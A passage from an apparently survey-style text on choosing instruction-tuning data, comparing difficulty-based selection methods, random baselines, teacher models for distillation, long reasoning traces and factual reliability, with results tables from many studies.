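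|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 32.3% | 13.4% | 5.89 | 34.9 |
| Middle third | 33.2% | 13.4% | 5.83 | 35.0 |
| Hardest third | 34.3% | 14.0% | 5.76 | 35.3 |
| All data, random order | 35.0% | 14.6% | 5.63 | 35.3 |
| All data, CAMPUS order | 35.9% | 15.2% | 5.95 | 36.9 |

Li, Lu and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Tree-Instruct to its ordering of data by node count. A node count is the same for every model and at every stage of training, and it is a poor measure of difficulty for code, where longer doesn't necessarily mean harder. When they ordered their own data by node count, the average score over LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B was 34.8, compared with 36.5 for a random order and 38.2 for their method, CAMPUS. The average multiplies the conversation score by ten.

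This explanation is plausible, but training on only one level also removes more content in the CAMPUS experiment than in the Tree-Instruct one. Tree-Instruct's three sets contain the same 1,000 instructions at different levels, so dropping the easier versions loses no topics. Each third of the CAMPUS data contains different examples, so dropping two thirds loses most of the content. Training on all the data in random order is a fairer baseline for testing the effect of ordering. CAMPUS beat that baseline by 1.6 points on LLaMA-7B, with about 70% of the gain coming from the conversation score. In code, it solved one more problem out of 164.

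Much of CAMPUS may also be unnecessary, because using only the list sorted by the scoring model gave an average of 36.8, almost the same as switching between all four lists.

Harder data was not better for every subject. The hardest third of the data gave the best results for mathematics and code, but the easiest third gave the best results for conversation, the subject closest to ordinary instruction following. This is only weak evidence that the best difficulty depends on the skill, because the differences are small and the thirds contain different proportions of each subject.

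### Selecting examples the model finds hard

A builder with a large dataset can also train only on the existing instructions that are hard for the model. They can pick examples whose instruction does little to help the model predict the answer, as measured by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), or examples the model learns late, as measured by Mekala and colleagues' learning percentage. To keep the subjects varied, Mekala and colleagues grouped similar examples and took the hardest from each group.

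In experiments with both the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, training on the hardest third produced better models than training on the full dataset, while the easiest third did worse than a random third. Larger models needed less data. OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, needed only 3% of Alpaca to match or beat the same model trained on all of it.

In a sample of 250 from the hardest 1% of Alpaca, six examples (2.4%) were faulty, compared with about 0.5% in the whole dataset. The hard examples also had answers about twice as long as average (547 characters compared with 270).

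To avoid bad or merely unpredictable examples, *D3* multiplies three scores for each example: how much it differs from those already selected, how reliable a stronger model rates it, and how hard it is after discounting loss from open-ended wording. In tests with Llama 2 7B, a model trained on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest perplexity lost to the full-data model on most questions. The full method did much better, but lost most of its advantage without the difficulty score. Removing the diversity score was far worse, which suggests that hard examples are useful only if they cover a wide range of tasks.

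Li, Lu and colleagues trained on easier batches first but eventually used the whole dataset. Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, instead look for tasks that the model does badly and train on those:

1. Use a reward model to remove low-quality examples.
2. Select a varied "seed" set from the rest and tune the base model on it.
3. Have the tuned model answer all the high-quality instructions, and use the reward model to score its answers.
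4. Select a varied set from the instructions with low scores, combine it with the seed set, and tune the original base model on both.

A useful comparison was between two sets of 4,000 examples from the same high-quality pool. One was chosen only for variety, while the other had 1,000 seed examples and 3,000 that the model had answered badly. The second set produced the better model, which is good evidence that a model's weaknesses can guide selection.

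The next table compares the methods by their *winning score*, which is (wins − losses) / test questions + 1. A score above 1 means the model beat one trained on the full dataset. The IFD results come from Han and Huang.

| Selection method | Model | Data kept | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 | 1.20 |
| MoDS | Llama 2 7B | 2% of Alpaca | 1.39 |
| D3 | Llama 2 7B | 5% of Alpaca | 1.27 |
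| D3 without difficulty | Llama 2 7B | 5% of Alpaca | 1.08 |
| D3 without diversity | Llama 2 7B | 5% of Alpaca | 0.38 |
| Highest perplexity | Llama 2 7B | 5% of Alpaca | 0.19 |
| Random | Llama 2 7B | 5% of Alpaca | 0.97 |

The scores for MoDS and D3 are not directly comparable because the studies used different judges. Training on 4,000 examples that MoDS selected from a mixed dataset of about 214,000 also gave better results than training on the full dataset.

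Han and Huang's own method selects useful demonstrations, most of which are not the examples with the highest IFD. On Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 1.22 and IFD scored 1.20. On instructions made with Evol-Instruct, their method scored 1.17 and IFD scored 1.19. Because two quite different ways of choosing examples gave almost equal results, difficulty may not be what made either one work.

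### How well random selection does

In the *D3* experiment, a random 5% of Alpaca was almost as good as all of it. Much of the apparent success of data selection may therefore come from redundancy in the full dataset, so a selection method should have to beat a random sample of the same size. Mekala and colleagues' method did this with 10% of the data, winning 54% to 59% of comparisons with a random sample from the same groups.

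At larger scales, the advantage mostly disappears. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), each method selected 10,000 examples from large and varied datasets. None consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A random sample of 10,000 probably contains many kinds of task and plenty of hard examples.

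*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random selection beat all but two of the methods it tested. The best method, RDS+, selects examples that resemble the tasks the builder cares about, so it measures relevance rather than difficulty. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the data, it scored 50.8, compared with 50.9 for training on everything. RDS+ beat random selection at every size, but it was worth the computation only for selections of roughly that size or larger.

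Coverage also seems to matter more than complexity in newer data. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built several sets of 20,000 instructions that differed in complexity and in the range of tasks they covered. Llama-3-8B improved with both, but its results followed coverage more closely. Their measure of complexity combined the number of skills an instruction needed with the base model's loss, so unusual wording or facts the model didn't know could also have raised it.

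Random selection can be a poor choice for specialised data. When Han and Huang tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 30% of a medical dataset, the model scored 65.3% on medical exam questions with their selection and 45.7% with a random sample. Tuning on the full dataset gave 71.3%. But choosing the hardest examples can be worse than random selection. In a test that *D3* reports on sales scripts for the shopping service Taobao Live, selecting 10% of the data by IFD gave a winning score of 0.71, compared with 0.93 for random selection and 1.11 for D3.

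### Longer answers, better writers and model judges

Han and Huang's results show how much answer length can matter. They tuned two models on the 10% of Evol-Instruct data with the highest IFD and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports win rates with and without a correction for length.

| Model and training data | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all data | 6.0% | 14.8% |
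| Llama-3.1-8B, hardest 10% | 6.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B, all data | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-7B, hardest 10% | 5.8% | 9.9% |

Selecting hard examples raised both models' ordinary win rates but lowered their length-corrected ones. Length doesn't explain every gain, since Llama-3.1-8B improved on both measures with the hardest 10% of Alpaca-GPT4. Still, a comparison that doesn't correct for length can show an effect in the wrong direction. The *D3* experiments instructed the judge to consider the level of detail, which probably also favoured longer answers.

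The model that writes the answers can also affect the result. Du, Zhao and colleagues applied Evol-Instruct to newer instructions and used stronger models to produce the data. They also had a strong model find faults in a tuned model's answers and write new instructions to address them. Llama-3-8B tuned on their 1.5 million examples reached a 36.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 8.5% when tuned on an older Evol-Instruct dataset of 143,000. Both datasets used the same rewriting method, so complexity alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

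In one comparison, Xu and colleagues controlled for which model wrote the answers by replacing the original Alpaca answers with answers from ChatGPT. Zhao, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to answer both the simple and the complex instructions. But GPT-4 also judged the results, so it may have given higher scores to models that imitated its style more closely.

Human judges don't always agree with model judges. On the hardest instructions in their test set, Xu and colleagues found that people preferred their model to ChatGPT, by 42.9% to 35.0%, while GPT-4 rated ChatGPT higher. Mekala and colleagues asked students to compare Llama-2 7B trained on the hardest 5% of Alpaca with the same model trained on all of it. The students preferred the model trained on the hardest 5% in 58 cases and the other in 50, with 42 ties. Training on the smaller dataset therefore worked about as well and saves computation,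 but the result doesn't show that harder data produced a better model.

### Complex instructions and unknown facts

These studies rarely measure factual accuracy. A model could therefore become better at following complex instructions and more likely to make things up, and most of the tests would record only the improvement.

The risk depends on how an instruction becomes harder. The ten-node pollution instruction requires facts about altitude, monitoring equipment and regulations that the original didn't. Deepening an instruction or making it more concrete also requires more facts. A word limit requires no new facts, and a table of emissions in the prompt gives the model data it would otherwise have to recall.

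Selecting examples that a model answers poorly can also bring in facts it doesn't know. If MoDS's reward model gives a low score to "Louisiana", the wrong answer to the question about Benedict, the method will treat the question as one the model needs to train on. NOVA, the filter by Si and colleagues, favours familiar examples instead, but selecting by familiarity alone harmed instruction following. Optimising only for accuracy or only for instruction following may therefore harm the other.

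A practical compromise is to make instructions harder by adding requirements, reasoning steps and supplied data, and to check whether the base model already knows any new facts a rewrite calls for. Builders should compare a model trained on the resulting data with one trained on a random sample of the same size and similar answer length, counting false claims as well as wins.

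## Choosing who writes the answers

Once a builder has chosen the instructions, the answers can come from people, a much stronger model, a slightly stronger one, or the model that will train on them. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the *teacher*, the model that learns from them the *student*, and the process *distillation*.

The strongest teacher makes the fewest mistakes, but its answers are also likely to be the furthest from what a small student knows and would write. Any of these writers can answer the same problem, so the choice of writer is separate from how hard the problems should be, which a later section covers.

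### What imitating ChatGPT changed

In early 2023, several groups tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers.

The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. ChatGPT's style had transferred almost completely. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA used a list 13% of the time before tuning and 81% afterwards. GPT-4 judged 98% of the tuned model's answers authoritative in tone, up from 57% before tuning.

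Factual accuracy got worse. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match. A model that has learned to write long answers in ChatGPT's style could fail this test even when it knows the fact. But adding more conversations didn't improve code or problem solving either, while a larger base model improved everything.

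The 6,000 short questions can't have taught LLaMA many of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues think tuning mostly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has, which would explain why practice on similar questions helped. They also repeat Schulman and Goldberg's warning that such imitation may teach a model to guess, but they didn't test this.

Distillation has since achieved much more, at least in mathematics. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained base models on long solutions to 5,000 problems. With solutions from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, Qwen-3-14B averaged 77.4% on four mathematics tests, not far below QwQ-32B's own 85.2%. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged only 27.1% after training on the same solutions. A few thousand examples can now produce strong reasoning, but the base model still matters as much as Gudibande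 and colleagues argued.

### When a larger teacher is worse

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected answers to the same 100,000 general instructions from 20 teacher models. They tuned five base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each teacher's answers. They scored each tuned model by averaging two win rates, one of them corrected for length.

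A model's size didn't reliably predict how well it taught, even within a model family. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B. But Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best teachers overall, so large size isn't a disadvantage in itself. Students also did relatively well with teachers from their own family.

GPT-4 was a surprisingly poor source of answers. On a second set of instructions, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 5.7% when trained on GPT-4's answers and 16.2% when trained on Qwen2.5-72B's. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and so appealed less to the judges. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the length-corrected win rates were just as far apart, at 6.6% and 19.2%.

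Tuning a student on every teacher's answers takes a lot of compute, so they looked for a way to rank teachers in advance. They treat the quality of the answers like the return on an investment, and a poor fit with the student like its risk. An excellent college textbook may teach a primary-school pupil very little. Fit isn't enough by itself, though, since a teacher could fit perfectly by giving simple, poor answers. Their *compatibility-adjusted reward* combines the two:

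$$\text{CAR}(D, \theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta\, L(D, \theta)}$$

Here *r*(*D*) is the average score that a reward model gives to the teacher's answers, *L*(*D*, θ) is the base model's average loss on them, and β sets how strongly a high loss lowers the result. Xu, Jiang and colleagues use β = 3. Suppose one teacher's answers have an average reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8. The first teacher scores 10 / 4 = 2.5 and the second scores 9 / 3.4 = 2.65, so the second is the better choice despite its lower reward. The formula only makes sense with positive rewards, because a higher loss would raise a negative score.

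Across the five students, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with how well the teachers' answers worked. The same reward model without the compatibility adjustment reached 0.87, and the student's perplexity alone reached 0.43. Most of the predictive power therefore came from answer quality, and the 0.02 gain from adding compatibility could be due to chance.

### Long reasoning traces and small students

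Two teachers can also solve the same mathematics problem in very different ways. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, collected short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and long ones from QwQ-32B-Preview, which tries several approaches and backtracks when one fails. In a separate comparison, they used Qwen2.5-72B as the large teacher and Qwen2.5-3B as the small one. For each comparison, they kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, then tuned ten student models that were already instruction-tuned.

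The table shows the difference in average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percentage points. A negative number means the student did worse with the long solutions or the large teacher.

| Student | Long solutions minus short | Large teacher minus small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
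| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and every larger one did better with long solutions. The teacher's size mattered less, since only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher.

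Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students struggle because they know too little about the subject, so the effect of size may partly be an effect of knowledge. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long solutions than the general model of the same size, and gained more from the large teacher. They also found larger gaps in base models than in instruction-tuned ones, so the table may understate the problem for a builder starting from a base model.

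The tokens that moved most in the students' rankings of likely next tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". In QwQ's solutions, "wait" often comes just before the model rechecks a step. A small student can learn to write "wait" without learning to find the mistake. In one example, a student trained on long solutions kept repeating the same thoughts and never stopped.

Mixing the two kinds of solution seemed to solve the problem. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9% when trained on one-fifth long solutions and four-fifths short ones, the best ratio they tried, compared with 43.4% on short solutions alone and 40.3% on long ones alone. Its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 576 after training on only short solutions and 3,385 after training on only long ones. A mixture with one-fifth of the solutions from the large teacher did equally well.

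*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) offers another possible explanation for this gain. The mixed runs used batches ten times larger for the same number of epochs, so they updated the model a tenth as often. When ordinary training on the large teacher's solutions used the same batch size, it matched or beat the mixture. This check used Qwen2.5-7B, which already learned better from the large teacher, so a mixture might still help a 3-billion-parameter student, but the original comparison doesn't show that it does. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that small students can get much worse after training on even a little long data.

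The number of updates matters because most of the students were worse at mathematics after distillation than before. Li, Yue and colleagues compared the tuned students only with each other. Their table may therefore mostly show which solutions harmed the students more, and fewer updates would reduce that harm regardless of the data.

Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers were at least 30 points more accurate than the students, so that there was more to learn. They used four students ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

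| Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers solved | Trained on every problem this teacher solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small (Qwen2.5-14B) | 65.7% | 67.5% |
| Large (Qwen2.5-72B) | 64.3% | 68.0% |
| Short solutions | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| Long solutions | 66.1% | 69.1% |

The small teacher was slightly better when both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems. The large teacher caught up when it could contribute solutions to every problem it had solved. Its main advantage was that it could solve more problems. On a bracket-matching task, for example, it supplied 90 correct solutions and the small teacher only 49.

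The differences are small, and most results come from a single run with about 100 test questions per task. On 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped, the smallest students still tended to do better with the small teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend the stronger teacher only when it is much stronger and a check shows that distillation improves on the original student. The check is worth doing in any case because it would have revealed the losses in mathematics.

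### Selecting answers that fit the student

A builder doesn't have to use one teacher for the whole dataset. GRAPE, which Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose, chooses a writer separately for each instruction:

1. Collect answers to the instruction from several models or existing datasets.
2. If the answers are checkable, discard the wrong ones.
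3. Compute the probability that the base model gives to each remaining answer, and keep the most probable.
4. Tune the base model on the selected answers as usual.

For the third step, the builder should probably use perplexity, because the raw probability of an answer falls with every token and so favours short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003.

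Zhang, Dai and Peng tested GRAPE on about 80,000 coding, mathematics and logic problems with answers from six models. The table shows average accuracy on coding and mathematics tests.

| Student | Dataset's original answers | Llama 3.1 405B's answers | Three times as many random answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 38.8% | 31.7% | 41.5% |
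| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1% | 42.9% | 39.4% | 56.7% |

GRAPE beat the strongest teacher's answers for every student. But the 11.6-point gain over the original answers for Qwen2.5-7B may be overstated, because that model's scores on two of the tests are identical to those of the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B, which looks like a copying error.

Fit also helped when the teacher stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each instruction from Qwen2.5-72B and trained Mistral-7B on the most probable one. Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate was 28.1%, compared with 25.8% when it was trained on the same teacher's answers without selection.

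For long reasoning, the most probable solution is a much weaker choice. Yang and colleagues collected 33 solutions to each problem from 11 teachers and tried several ways of choosing one. Taking the most probable solution was better than a random choice by only 0.7 to 3.2 points for four students, and slightly worse for the fifth. Their explanation is that such solutions contain little the student hasn't already learned. They instead look for solutions whose tokens are improbable but still among the student's top choices. Their score, the *rank-surprisal ratio*, is

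$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\ 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

where *p*_k is the student's probability for token *k*, and rank_k is 1 for the student's most probable token at that point, 2 for the next, and so on. Lower scores are better. A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 9.5, so a solution full of such tokens scores badly for being too familiar. One with probability 0.001 and rank 80 has a ratio of 11.6, because it is too foreign. A token with probability 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of only 0.9.

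| Student | Random solution | Most probable solution | Lowest rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 70.2% | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 23.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.7% | 46.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 53.9% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.9% | 28.9% | 34.8% |

The gains are large and consistent, but all the training problems were in mathematics. The ratio is also untested on factual answers, where it could be risky. If a model hasn't learned where Benedict is, "Hubbard" might still rank fairly high among many improbable names, and the ratio would make the answer look like good training data.

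In the same experiments, a teacher's accuracy only weakly predicted its students' accuracy. The average correlation across the 11 teachers was 0.23, and there was no correlation with the teacher's size. Qwen-2.5-3B reached 29.6% with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher and 33.3% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. For the much stronger Qwen-3-14B, the two teachers gave almost equal results. The smaller teacher was itself strong, though, scoring 87.3% on the tests. A builder can compare teachers with the rank-surprisal ratio, since 200 solutions from each were enough to pick nearly the best one.

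*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains why fit should matter more in long solutions. During training, the student learns each step as a continuation of the teacher's earlier steps, but in use it has to continue from its own steps. Small departures add up until it reaches a point unlike anything in its training. A student with a 99% chance of staying on the teacher's path at each step has a 37% chance of still being on it after 100 steps.

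*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a more direct test of fit, which gives the student the beginning of a correct solution and measures how often the student can finish it. The test takes more compute than a probability score, but it checks whether the student can use the teacher's steps, not just how likely the student is to produce them.

### Answers from the student or from people

A student model's own answers match it most closely, and FLAME uses them for factual requests. For reasoning, they can match it too closely. For each of three students, Zhang and colleagues tuned the base model on other models' solutions, had the tuned copy write new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Average accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower than with the original solutions. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety, but errors in the tuned copy's solutions could also have contributed.

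Developers can filter out some of the mistakes in model-written answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model proposes solutions, checks them several times with different prompts, and trains only on those that pass. This method needs no reference answers, but the model is likely to miss errors that come from gaps in its own knowledge.

When the student can't solve a problem, one option is to show a model the correct answer and ask it for the reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on this reasoning lowered scores on a mathematics test by 16.2 points compared with reasoning written without seeing the answer. Most of the harm came from solutions that stated the answer early instead of working it out. Filtering by the final answer doesn't remove these solutions, because they can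 all end correctly. Telling the model to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

Training on solutions written without seeing the answer left accuracy at 95.1%, compared with 95.2% before tuning, while training on the dataset's reference data lowered it to 90.8%. For a model already this good at a task, the safest answers had no measurable benefit or harm.

People can supply knowledge that no available model has, and they don't copy a teacher model's errors. But Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that long chains of thought are extremely hard to write by hand, which is one reason developers turned to distillation. Experts may also skip steps that a student needs, for example by answering 37 × 24 with only 888. It therefore makes sense for people to supply the facts and check the results, and for a model to write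 out the reasoning.

### Whether students make up their reasoning

A student that can't follow its teacher may learn less, or it may learn to write convincing reasoning with false steps. Most of the studies above measure only final answers, so their results don't show which happened. A correct final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, since students can gain from distillation even when the steps in the training solutions are shuffled, according to earlier work cited in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026).

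*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* provides the most direct evidence of made-up steps. It checks the facts in each reasoning step of one medical model before and after distillation. The model's answers became more accurate, but its steps became less factually reliable. Cautious wording still helped identify doubtful steps within a solution, but it didn't reflect the overall decline, so a reader would have had little warning of it. The audit covers one student and one training recipe, so it can't show whether a weaker teacher would have caused less harm.

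Distilling another model's reasoning can also damage factual recall. Yao and colleagues used two sets of factual questions to test models that had been tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions without any later reinforcement learning.

| Student | SimpleQA, before and after | TriviaQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2%, 3.9% | 63.2%, 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1%, 5.2% | 64.3%, 58.6% |
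| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7%, 7.4% | 64.1%, 63.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9%, 16.9% | 74.1%, 75.2% |

The smallest student lost by far the most accuracy. As in the PaLM 2-S experiment, this loss isn't in itself evidence of more confabulation. Yao and colleagues also found that after distillation, the models' probabilities predicted less reliably whether their answers were right, and their internal states contained less information about uncertainty. A model that has lost this information has less basis for deciding whether to say "I don't know".

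Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning answered more factual questions correctly than their non-reasoning counterparts, but this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning repairs the damage. The Qwen3-32B comparison was between two modes of the same finished model, so it shows the benefit of reasoning before answering rather than the effect of training.

Better-fitting answers might reduce the problem, but there is little evidence for this. With another dataset, GRAPE raised scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.2 to 1.7 points compared with randomly chosen answers.

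In mathematics, small students that fail seem mostly to learn less, and the most visible symptom is endless repetition. In medicine, where the reasoning steps contain facts, there is evidence of confabulated reasoning. A builder working in such a field could train two copies of the same student, each on a different teacher's solutions to the same problems. Experts could then count the false steps in each copy's solutions, separately for those with right and wrong final answers. If the copy trained on the stronger teacher's solutions gets more answers right but writes more false steps in the solutions with right answers, choosing a teacher by accuracy alone would be a mistake for anyone who relies on the explanations.

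## How hard reasoning problems should be for a given amount of data

The comparisons of teachers mostly kept the problems fixed and changed the solutions. Anyone building a dataset also has to choose the problems, and the best-known recipes differ on how hard those should be. Two datasets from 2025, s1 and LIMO, exclude problems that fairly strong models can already solve. GRAPE and similar methods favour data close to what the model would write itself. Liu and colleagues argue that the best difficulty depends on how many examples the dataset builder has, so neither rule holds in every case.

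### Two small datasets of hard problems

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Gemini reasoning model write a solution to each. They then reduced the set in four steps:

1. Remove questions where the request to Gemini failed, which left 54,116.
2. Remove badly formatted examples, which left 51,581.
3. Remove every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answers correctly, which left 24,496.
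4. Pick a subject area at random, then pick a question from it, giving longer solutions a better chance. Repeat until the dataset has 1,000 examples.

Muennighoff and colleagues exempted 384 of the final 1,000 problems from the difficulty filter because they already trusted the sources. A model graded the solutions and marked only 53.6% of them correct. The researchers kept the incorrect solutions because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

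Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started from tens of millions of mathematics problems and filtered more strictly:

1. Remove problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves within four attempts.
2. Have a stronger reasoning model attempt each remaining problem 32 times. Keep only those it solves one to three times, a pass rate of 3% to 9%. This left 2,125 problems.
3. Collect solutions from three reasoning models and score them by length and by how often they use words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". Keep the best solution to each problem, then the 800 best overall.

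These steps apply to the July 2025 revision of the dataset. The original February release had 817 examples, according to the project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

Both groups trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, LIMO's model scored 63.3% and s1's scored 50.0%. LIMO reported 16.5% for the starting model and s1 reported 26.7%, so small differences on this test mean little.

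How much of the success came from difficulty is less clear. A model trained on 1,000 random questions from the s1 pool scored 36.7% on AIME, solving four fewer problems than the model trained on the selected 1,000, but the selected questions were more varied as well as harder. Selecting for difficulty alone, by taking the 1,000 examples with the longest solutions, gave 90.4% on a second mathematics test, MATH500, against 93.0% for the full method. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME and 92.8% on MATH500, about the same as the selected 1,000, but took 394 GPU hours instead of 7.

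Ye and colleagues tested difficulty more directly. They built three sets of 500 problems, from easy to hard, and had DeepSeek-R1 write all the solutions. Training on the hardest set gave 51.5% accuracy on AIME 2024, 16 points higher than training on the easiest. But the hardest set consisted of older AIME problems, so it was also the closest match to the test, and its solutions were longer.

The same hard examples worked much less well on weaker models. After training on LIMO's 800 examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.5% on AIME 2024 and the 72-billion-parameter one scored 68.3%. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with less mathematics in its pretraining, scored 9.2%, compared with 63.3% for the newer model of the same size. These are final scores rather than gains from training, but they suggest that a few hundred hard examples mainly help a model that already has most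 of the skills it needs.

*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) adds to the case for hard data. It selects difficult and varied solutions, judging difficulty by the model's loss on the first 100 tokens. This method outperformed other selection methods by at most 1.7%.

### A grid of difficulty and data size

Liu and colleagues began by splitting three datasets into thirds by solution length, their main measure of difficulty. They tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third. They tested the models tuned on science data on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the others on MATH500.

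| Dataset | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000 examples) | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath (200,000 examples) | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience (200,000 examples) | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

Data size alone doesn't seem to explain this table. OpenMath is twice as large as OpenR1-Math, yet an easier third of it works best, which wouldn't happen if more data always favoured harder problems. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because each third's difficulty is relative to its own dataset.

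In a second test, Liu and colleagues used only OpenR1-Math and treated examples with longer solutions as harder. They trained on samples of different sizes after removing either the hardest 10% of examples or the easiest 10%. Removing the hardest examples helped when the sample was small, and removing the easiest helped when it was large.

They then varied both factors together. From OpenMath's 3.2 million worked problems, they formed seven bands by solution length: under 1,000 tokens, then up to 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 and 20,000. From each band they drew eight training sets, doubling in size from 1,000 examples to 128,000. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each set and measured the change in average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

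At any fixed data size, accuracy rose with difficulty, peaked and then fell. The peak moved towards harder problems as the dataset grew. Adding data at any fixed difficulty helped until the gains levelled off, which happened sooner with easy data. The 7-billion-parameter model also benefited from a wider range of difficulty than the smaller one.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced solution length with other measures of difficulty. One was the loss of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each solution. Since this was the model being trained, its loss measures how difficult the solution is relative to that model. With little data, the best examples had a loss of 0.6 to 0.8 per token (a perplexity of about 2). With a lot of data, the best range was 1.2 to 1.4 (a perplexity of 3.3 to 4.1).

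The other measure was how often a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, failed the problem. The best range moved from failure rates below 25% to rates between 25% and 50%. The large model usually solves even the problems in the harder range, whereas LIMO kept only problems that its strong model nearly always failed. The two models' pass rates aren't directly comparable, but LIMO's problems were probably much harder than the ones that worked best here.

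The same trends appeared with Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics and with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on science questions. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues, from outside language models, that also favours easy examples when data are scarce and hard ones when they are plentiful.

### Two ways that training fails

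Real problems differ in topic and wording as well as difficulty, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with arithmetic problems from iGSM, an existing generator. In one example, a travel backpack holds 7 calculators, a multi-day pack holds 8 times as many, and a rucksack holds 22 hole punchers for every calculator in the other two bags. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so the multi-day pack holds 10 calculators, the two bags hold 17 together, and the rucksack holds 6 hole punchers, which is the answer. The problem also describes irrelevant items.

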